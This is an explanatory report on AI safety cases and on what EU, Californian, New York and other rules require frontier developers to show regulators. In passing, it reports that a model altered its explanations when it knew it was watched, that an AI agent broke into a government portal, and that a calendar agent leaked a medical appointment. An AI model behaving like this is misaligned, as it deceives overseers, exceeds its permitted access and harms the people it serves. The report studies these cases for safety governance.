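# Safety cases and how AI developers prove safety claims to regulators

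## What it means to demonstrate that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military equipment have written safety cases for decades, especially in Britain, where regulators review them before allowing certain hazardous activities to start. Since 2024, researchers, government bodies and AI companies have worked on adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The people a system could harm cannot check a company's safety claim themselves, so someone has to decide whether the company's argument and evidence are sufficient.

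Suppose anyone with a free online account can use a trillion-parameter model, while a second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer tells a regulator that, in this setting, the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a similar example to show the structure of a safety case, without claiming that a case built this way would be sound. A clean record would give the regulator little reason to believe the developer, because even a model a thousand times more dangerous than claimed would most likely cause no such event in its first year.

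To show that an AI system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

A **safety claim** is a true-or-false statement that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. The developer's statement is a safety claim because it specifies a harm, a level and a setting. "Our model is safe" is not a safety claim, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. The **top-level claim** is the single statement that the whole safety case is meant to support.

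**Evidence** is any record of observation or analysis that bears on whether the claim is true. Here it would include the results of capability tests, reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model, and a forecast of how much more the model will be able to do after release, when users have better prompts and tools.

The **argument** is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. In the example, the developer makes an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. The developer lists the capabilities that a catastrophe would require, sets a red line for each, and shows that the model's test results fall below every line. This reasoning depends on assumptions that the test results don't establish. The list of capabilities must be complete, the red lines must be set at the right levels, and the testers must have gotten the model to perform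 as well as it can. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the claim can be false even when every test result is accurate.

Evidence alone does not settle whether an AI system is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as its best-aligned system yet. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that, on one internal benchmark of how models behave when they operate a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. The result is useful, but it does not measure the level of risk in the world, and it does not show how bad the remaining 3.4% were or what rate would have been too high. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and saw the model alter its explanations when it recognised that someone was watching. Anyone using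 the benchmark to predict Astra's behaviour in ordinary use would have to address these findings.

**Assurance** means justified confidence that a claim is true, or the work that produces that confidence. The **burden of proof** determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a safety case, the developer carries this burden. Buhl and colleagues start by assuming that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Suppose biologists disagree about whether the developer put the red line for weapons knowledge in the right place. Unresolved doubt counts against release when the developer carries the burden, but if the regulator carried it, the model would be released despite that doubt.

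Writers on AI usually borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The Ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which appears in its online guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given environment". The case must be comprehensible so that readers can follow the reasoning and find faults in it. Its conclusion applies only to the stated application and environment, so a case for a model behind a monitored interface does not support the safety of the same model once anyone can download it.

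ASEMS also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which can include history, analysis, expert judgement and tests, and may be stored in several places. The report summarises the case at one stage of a project. A regulator who receives only the report needs some way to access the underlying argument and evidence.

### How a safety case differs from other safety documents

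AI companies already publish many safety documents, which are easy to confuse with one another. For the trillion-parameter model above, they would divide roughly as follows.

| Document | What it is | What it would contain for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on severe risks across all its models | The red lines, and the measures that follow when any model crosses one |
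| System card | A public description of one model, usually issued at release | How the developer trained the model, its known weaknesses, selected test results |
| Risk assessment | An analysis of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | The routes by which the model might help to kill 1,000 people, with an estimate for each |
| Test report | The method and results of particular tests | Scores on a set of biology tasks, and how hard the testers tried to raise them |
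| Audit | An independent examination against stated criteria, ending in a written opinion | An outside firm's opinion on whether the developer ran the tests that its framework promises |
| Safety case | A structured argument that one system is acceptably safe in one setting | The reasoning from all of this material to the one-in-ten-million claim |

People most often confuse the framework with the safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices line up with Californian and European requirements, covers a whole class of models. Even if a developer showed that it had followed such a framework exactly for one particular model, this would not be a safety case on Buhl and colleagues' account, because the developer must also justify the framework by explaining why these red lines, and not lower ones, keep the risk acceptable.

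They draw a related line between outcomes and everything else. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" is a statement about a process, and "the design meets the standard" is a statement about a product. A safety case has to end in a statement about the risk itself. This is also why an audit cannot stand in for one. An auditor who confirms that the developer ran every promised test has confirmed exactly that, and the tests may have been the wrong ones. (An auditor can examine the safety case itself, which is a different and harder job.)

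A risk assessment is the closest thing to a safety case, and a good safety case has one at its core. But a developer can list hazards and put a number on each without defending the list or the numbers. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that a risk assessment is not suitable and sufficient just because an operator has written one.

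### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting rules

Whether an operator needs to write a safety case depends on how the law defines the operator's duty. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator lists the measures an operator must take. Nineteenth-century American steamboat law, for example, required pressure tests on boilers and a safety valve. An AI law in this style might list tests that every developer must run and requests that every model must refuse. Under goal-setting rules, the law states what the operator must achieve, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and shows that the chosen measures are enough.

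The main British goal is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually phrase as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). To test this, ONR asks what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. The only acceptable reason for not doing more is that the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the particular operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR counts a fixed numerical limit as prescriptive even where the operator is free to choose how to meet it. A statute that fixed the one-in-ten-million figure would therefore be prescriptive, but the developer would still need extensive argument to show that its system met the figure.

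Prescriptive regulation is easier for both sides day to day. The developer carries out a list of required measures and keeps proof, which an inspector with modest training can check. The regulator has the hard work of determining beforehand which measures prevent the harm, and of revising the list as the technology changes. A developer who has done everything on the list has no reason to look for a hazard the regulator missed. Buhl and colleagues trace the rise of safety cases to this weakness, which a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s exposed.

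Under goal-setting regulation, the developer, rather than the regulator, must find the hazards, choose the safeguards and defend the choice. This makes sense where the developer understands the system better than anyone in government. The regulator must then judge an unfamiliar argument written by people who know more than it does and want a particular answer. This requires expert staff and more time, and two inspectors may disagree.

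Most working regimes mix the two. For familiar hazards, ONR lets operators rely on "relevant good practice", meaning controls that have normally been enough in similar circumstances. It asks for a detailed demonstration from first principles when the hazard is novel or complex. Frontier AI has little settled practice, so a goal-setting regime for it would depend heavily on these more demanding demonstrations.

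### From reactors and oil platforms to other industries

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. That year's Nuclear Installations Act required a licence, with certain exceptions, to install or operate a nuclear plant on a site. Today a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets operators choose the format, but its guide *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) directs inspectors to look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design, and engineers only began to set out an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when they had to account for reactors whose shutdown systems depended on computers.

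The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on the North Sea platform set off fires that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found failures of communication and weak management control at the operator, Occidental. Inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted the company over some of them, as the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen criticised the inspection system for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole. He made 106 recommendations, which the government accepted. Operators would have to submit a safety case for each installation, and no new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mainly set goals, with some detailed rules remaining. The resulting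 regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

Tony Barrell, who ran the new offshore regulator inside HSE, gave what is still the clearest account of what a safety case adds. Operators of hazardous plants on land had been required to submit safety reports to the authorities since 1984. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explains that those reports only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. The regulator therefore had to decide whether to formally accept each case, since it would make little sense to demand a demonstration and then decline to judge it. The burden of proof stayed with the operator throughout. Barrell thought operators would benefit more than the regulator, because preparing a case was supposed to teach them about their own risks.

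Judging safety demonstrations was expensive. Barrell's division began in April 1991 with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

Safety cases spread to railways, defence, health software and automated vehicles, and more recently to high-rise buildings, despite limited evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues concede that few empirical studies exist, although practitioners mostly consider the method effective. Critics think it produces a false sense of assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written merely to justify a decision already made, and the notorious example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

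### Safety cases for frontier AI

Two papers in 2024 applied the idea to frontier AI. Joshua Clymer and co-authors proposed that developers give a structured rationale for why a system is unlikely to do significant harm in a particular setting, and pointed to the six British industries that already used the method. Buhl and colleagues then described how companies could use safety cases to make their own release decisions and how regulators could use them to check compliance. They argued that a method that leaves the choice of tests and safeguards open would survive rapid technical change better than a fixed list.

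AISI began a research programme on safety cases in the same year. Models at the time lacked the abilities needed for some of the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so AISI thought capability tests were enough to rule those outcomes out. It expected more capable models to need other kinds of argument, which nobody yet knew how to complete, so it planned to write "sketches" of the reasoning and evidence a full case would need. Two developers had already included the idea in their policies for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote of "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind of a safety case that a red team, a group assigned to attack it, would validate.

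Some safety engineers doubt that AI researchers have borrowed more than the name "safety case" from other industries. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI work on safety cases starts with a finished model and tests it for dangers before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety. They add that the AI papers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, which is a poor justification unless AI researchers also adopt the methods behind that record. The criticism is fair to much of the early work, which took release as its main example, but less fair to the definition of a safety case, since Buhl and colleagues noted that in some industries the case begins before the system exists and changes with it.

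By the end of 2026, developers had begun working on safety cases that start earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, offers first guidelines for documenting safety before a major training run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The law requires less than a full safety case. A year after passing its frontier AI statute, California was still working out how to implement it, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2026). That statute and the EU's code of practice mostly require developers to produce documents, such as a safety framework or a report on a model. On Barrell's distinction, most of these duties are closer to the onshore reports of 1984 than to the offshore safety case.

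## Working out what the law requires a developer to show

Most laws on frontier AI apply once the computing power used to train a model passes a set figure. The most demanding document that these laws and the EU's code of practice call for is a justification of the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place), because the developer has to explain why releasing the model is acceptable at all.

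### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all these providers have basic documentation duties from 2 August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the EU as a whole, have further duties. Training compute is the main guide to who is covered. A model normally counts as general-purpose from 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵.

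According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to a model kept in-house if the company uses it for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, every provider must prepare:

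- technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation
- information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and cannot do
- a policy for complying with copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training.

The technical documentation has the most bearing on safety. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, Annex XI of the Act requires it to include at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The provider must also describe the training data, computing power and energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also document its evaluation methods, their results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

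The provider must keep this file up to date but has to hand it over only if a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, requests it. Officials may therefore never read it. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the file unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. An accompanying recital, which explains the law's purpose, adds that providers should evaluate the model before it first reaches the market. The article sets no risk level above which the provider must withhold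 the model, and the provider does not need permission to release it.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical specification written by European standards bodies). Following the standard would bring a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, as Meta chose to do when it declined to sign the code in July 2025. The provider bears the burden of proof, as in a safety case, but it has to prove that it carried out its duties under the Act, which it could do without proving that its model is safe.

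### The Code of Practice and the justification for accepting risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into detailed commitments. Georgetown University's CSET notes that the Code is voluntary but expects its Safety and Security chapter to influence what other countries treat as normal practice. A company that signs the chapter agrees to write two documents.

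The Safety and Security Framework covers all the signatory's models with systemic risk. The signatory sets out there how it will identify, analyse and limit four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It also defines tiers of risk and decides in advance how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the whole framework, but the public may see only a summary.

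The Model Report covers one model, and the AI Office should have it by the time the signatory releases that model. The signatory describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and attaches any reports from outside evaluators. It must also explain why it is going ahead, by justifying in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and listing foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report that already contains the justification and the list of conditions.

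For frontier models, this is the closest that European rules come to requiring a safety case. The signatory has to reach a conclusion about the risk itself, defend it, and say what would overturn it. But the Code does not prescribe how to connect the evidence to the conclusion, so one company might supply a few paragraphs of expert judgement and another a full structured argument. Each signatory also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office does not approve the report before release, but it can question the provider and investigate afterwards.

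### The separate file for high-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act covers systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, scoring credit or controlling borders. A developer that sells its model as a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a second technical file, whose contents Annex IV specifies. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

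The provider must complete the file before putting the system on the market. The file covers the system's design, data, accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The Act does set a test of outcome here, because the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. For most uses the provider then certifies its own compliance, but some biometric systems and regulated products need a certificate from an outside body.

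This file would be of little use to a regulator worried about catastrophe. The provider has to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. A file for a hiring tool might show convincingly that the tool treats applicants fairly, without addressing whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon.

### California's SB 53

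California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be classed as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Californian law. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

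A large developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from using models inside the company.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, explain how much outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps they took under the framework. A system card with the same information meets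 the requirement.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Without these summaries, outsiders would learn very little about models used only inside a company. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. They cover only the assessments the developer has made, and how often and how thoroughly it makes them depends largely on its own framework.

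California's definition of catastrophic risk limits the scope of all these documents. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model would therefore seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause. The EU Code's cyber offence category does not exclude supervised attacks, so a developer that tests only for the risks in California's definition could miss one that it must assess in Europe.

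Under SB 53, no California official approves a developer's safety documents before the developer releases a model, and the developer doesn't have to publish an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does have to publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes its framework. If it redacts a published document, it must justify the redaction as far as it safely can.

### New York's RAISE Act

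New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed so much after the legislature passed it in June 2025 that older descriptions of it are unreliable. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final law omits the original bill's ban on large developers deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a developer would have needed an argument about the risk itself.

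Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and dropped the original test based on the cost of training. The amended act, which the New York State Senate publishes as S. 8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk match California's, and so do the contents of the framework and the transparency report. The differences mostly give the state more leverage:

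- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter. California's wording is only that it describes how the developer "approaches" them.
- The developer can propose a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, but the state has to agree to it.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the documents and can consider further reporting or publication duties. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparably broad power in the main provisions of SB 53.
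- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs.

The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing that would help the office decide whether a model is safe. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and the office can penalise a developer that fails to file.

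Federal policy could disrupt both state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and a policy framework that calls for overriding state rules on AI development. Both come from the executive branch, and only Congress or the courts could displace the state duties. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger federal duty. Their bill would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced systems.

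### Australia, Britain, South Korea and China

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate protections that frontier AI companies must adopt. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and OpenAI told the government only in September, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

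The plan is still a statement of policy. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government gave no draft bill, start date or threshold for which companies the plan would cover. Parliament may receive a bill in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, including placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that these do not change the law either. The details to check in the bill are whether it requires evaluation before release and whether a bad result could prevent release.

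Britain relies on voluntary testing. AISI examines models, often before release, but companies can decline or limit access, and AISI has no power to approve or block a release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, leading developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That promise concerns outcomes more directly than SB 53 does, but no regulator can enforce it.

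South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and to give the science ministry the results. By contrast, under Article 53 of the EU Act, officials receive a risk assessment only if they request it. The Korean reporting duty does not amount to approval before release.

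China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. In practice, they need to complete registration before launch. The evidence mostly concerns training data and what the model will say, and political content is prominent among the tests, so a service could pass with little evidence about whether its model can conduct a cyberattack.

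### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it through a paid online service in the EU, California and New York on 1 March 2027. The company has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and does not sell the model for any high-risk use. It would need the following documents.

| Document | Required in | Main contents | Who receives it | When |
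|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of systemic risk | EU | Evidence that the model passes 10²⁵ operations | Commission | Within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will pass the line |
| Technical documentation | EU | Design, training, testing and evaluation results | AI Office or national authority, on request | Ready at release, then kept current |
| Information for product builders | EU | Capabilities, limits and technical requirements | Companies using the model | At release |
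| Copyright policy and training summary | EU | Approach to copyright, sources of training content | Public, for the summary | At release |
| Safety and Security Framework | EU, under the Code | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, safeguards, responsibilities | AI Office | Before release |
| Model Report | EU, under the Code | Risk assessment, safeguards, justification for accepting the remaining risk | AI Office | By release, with limited room for delay |
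| Frontier AI framework | California, New York | Thresholds, safeguards, governance, internal use | Public | In place before release, reviewed yearly |
| Transparency report | California, New York | Basic facts, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Public | Before or at release |
| Internal-use summaries | California, New York | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | One office in each state | Normally every three months |
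| Disclosure statement | New York | Identity, owners and contacts | Department of Financial Services | Before developing or operating the model there, then every two years |

The work begins well before March. The company may have to notify the Commission during training, and internal-use summaries can be due before the public knows about the model. If all goes well, the company can release the model on the planned day without approval from any official.

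One framework can serve several laws. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a template for a hypothetical developer in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template draws mainly on the EU Code and adds material from SB 53. A developer would still have to check each jurisdiction's definitions, because an assessment that covers only the states' definition of catastrophic risk would leave out harmful manipulation, which the Code includes.

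### How OpenAI maps its documents to these laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU. OpenAI records the results for each model in a Model Report, which it also treats as its Californian transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention New York, but that state's duties are close enough to California's that most of the text would carry over.

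OpenAI still bases its own decisions about severe risks on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to its announcement, the newer document applies relevant parts of that approach to the company's legal obligations. A reviewer therefore needs both documents, because the rules for deciding whether to release a model may be in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did not write for regulators.

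To meet the EU's requirement for a justification, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its framework does not define those levels. For example, the framework sorts weapons-related capabilities into three tiers: minor help for experts, meaningful help for novices making known biological or chemical threats, and enabling an expert to create a dangerous new threat. It does not specify which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each tier. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory, and harmful manipulation has no worked-out tiers yet.

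OpenAI commits to treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so an outsider could read the whole framework and still not be able to predict which models OpenAI would hold back.

The framework also covers internal use less fully than SB 53 does. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal risks from models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 imposes a duty that covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with circumvention as one example. The difference may only be loose drafting, and OpenAI may well assess the other risks elsewhere, but a Californian official reading the quarterly summaries would have good reason to check.

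### Policies that a developer must follow and conclusions it must defend

The company in the example could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would reach it for years. It could then publish the threshold, test the new model, truthfully report that the model falls below it, and release the model with no special safeguards. The company would still have met its main duties in California and New York, because the statutes there require a large developer to define thresholds and follow its framework, but let the developer choose the thresholds.

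Legislators had reasons to stop at requiring publication. It lets researchers, journalists and competitors compare thresholds, and a company that wants to weaken a threshold has to explain why in public. Duties to publish are also easy to check, which suits a state office with few technical staff. California's legislature acknowledged the limits of its approach, writing in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

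In Europe, the same company would have to explain to the AI Office why the resulting risk is acceptable, and a threshold chosen for convenience would be hard to defend. But the company has this duty only because it signed the Code. If it had refused, it would still have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 and show the Commission how it complied, but the Act does not explicitly require it to justify the remaining risk. South Korea's law similarly requires companies to manage risk and report the results, but does not explicitly require them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

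A developer working under all these laws should probably write the European justification first. The developer can then base the state transparency reports on the same assessments, after checking them against the states' definitions. A developer that starts with the state documents will have a policy and a set of test results, but will still have to work out why they show that the model is safe enough to release.

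## Stating the claim: which system, which harm, and how safe is safe enough

A developer has to state exactly what it is claiming before it can defend the risk of releasing a model. "Our model is safe" is too vague, because "our model" could mean several systems and "safe" could refer to various harms and levels of risk.

### Rewriting "our model is safe"

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model called M, and a regulator worries that somebody will use M to plan a chemical attack. The developer can start by naming the system as version 3 of M, with web search and a filter that blocks requests about dangerous chemistry. Without the filter, or with an added tool for ordering laboratory supplies, the same model would carry a different risk, so the claim must name the version, the tools and the safeguards. Naming the system is harder for a company that builds its product on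 another company's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so evidence about last month's version may not hold for this month's.

The developer then adds the setting, which is a paid online service. Customers cannot download M, so they cannot remove the filter.

Choosing the period takes more thought. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and what tools they attach to it. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that twelve months fits a company's business cycle. But building a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside the period.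 The developer can avoid this by counting any help M gives during the year, whenever the attack happens.

For the harm, the developer chooses a chemical attack that kills at least 50 people. It counts only attacks that would not have happened but for M, a test that courts use to decide whether one thing caused another. Finally it adds a risk threshold. The claim now reads:

> The chance is below 1 in 20,000 that, in the 12 months after release, version 3 of M (with web search and its chemistry filter switched on) will give customers of our paid online service help that leads to a chemical attack that kills at least 50 people and would not otherwise have happened.

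Nobody can directly observe a chance of 1 in 20,000, but critics can now challenge the claim. For example, a reviewer who found that a well-known trick defeats the filter would have a specific reason to think the claim false.

### Finding the harms before testing for them

The claim about M covers only chemical attacks. The developer has to look for hazards, or potential sources of harm, to decide which other claims it needs. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers always begin by defining the system and identifying its hazards.

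Engineers in aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method developed at MIT, to find harm that arises from the way parts of a system interact, even when every part works. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a version in which analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then model who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might occur.

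*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. Possible losses include a leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and a delay in hearing about changes, because the other people at a meeting value prompt notice. In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

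STPA gives analysts a fixed list of ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies the list to the calendar agent's emails and to an engineer's power to shut down a frontier model, an example from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

| Way the action can be unsafe | The agent emails the people at a meeting | An engineer shuts down a model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Colleagues arrive at the old time | A model that has stopped responding to its operator keeps running |
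| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The email reveals a medical appointment | The engineer stops a model that is working normally |
| It comes too early or too late | The email arrives after the meeting | The engineer waits until the model has refused several commands |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent tells only some of the colleagues | The analysis lists no case |

Doshi and colleagues use the losses to derive requirements that a developer could turn into claims. For example, the agent must leave private information out of its emails unless the user explicitly allows it, and it must promptly tell everyone at the meeting about a change.

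A developer that tested only for the harms it expected could easily miss this leak. Doshi and colleagues find that most research on controlling how information flows through agents focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The calendar agent could pass every prompt-injection test and still reveal the appointment, because this leak doesn't involve an attacker.

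STPA lists hazards but does not estimate how likely each one is. Doshi and colleagues also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose one. Frontier developers face the same difficulty, and few seem to have tackled it methodically. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

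Somebody also has to decide which hazards are serious enough to include. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A developer that sets the threshold that high may ignore small failures that could be early signs of a large one.

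### How other industries decide what is tolerable

After naming a harm, the developer needs to say how low its probability must be. British regulators have published figures for this since the late 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector for the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them.

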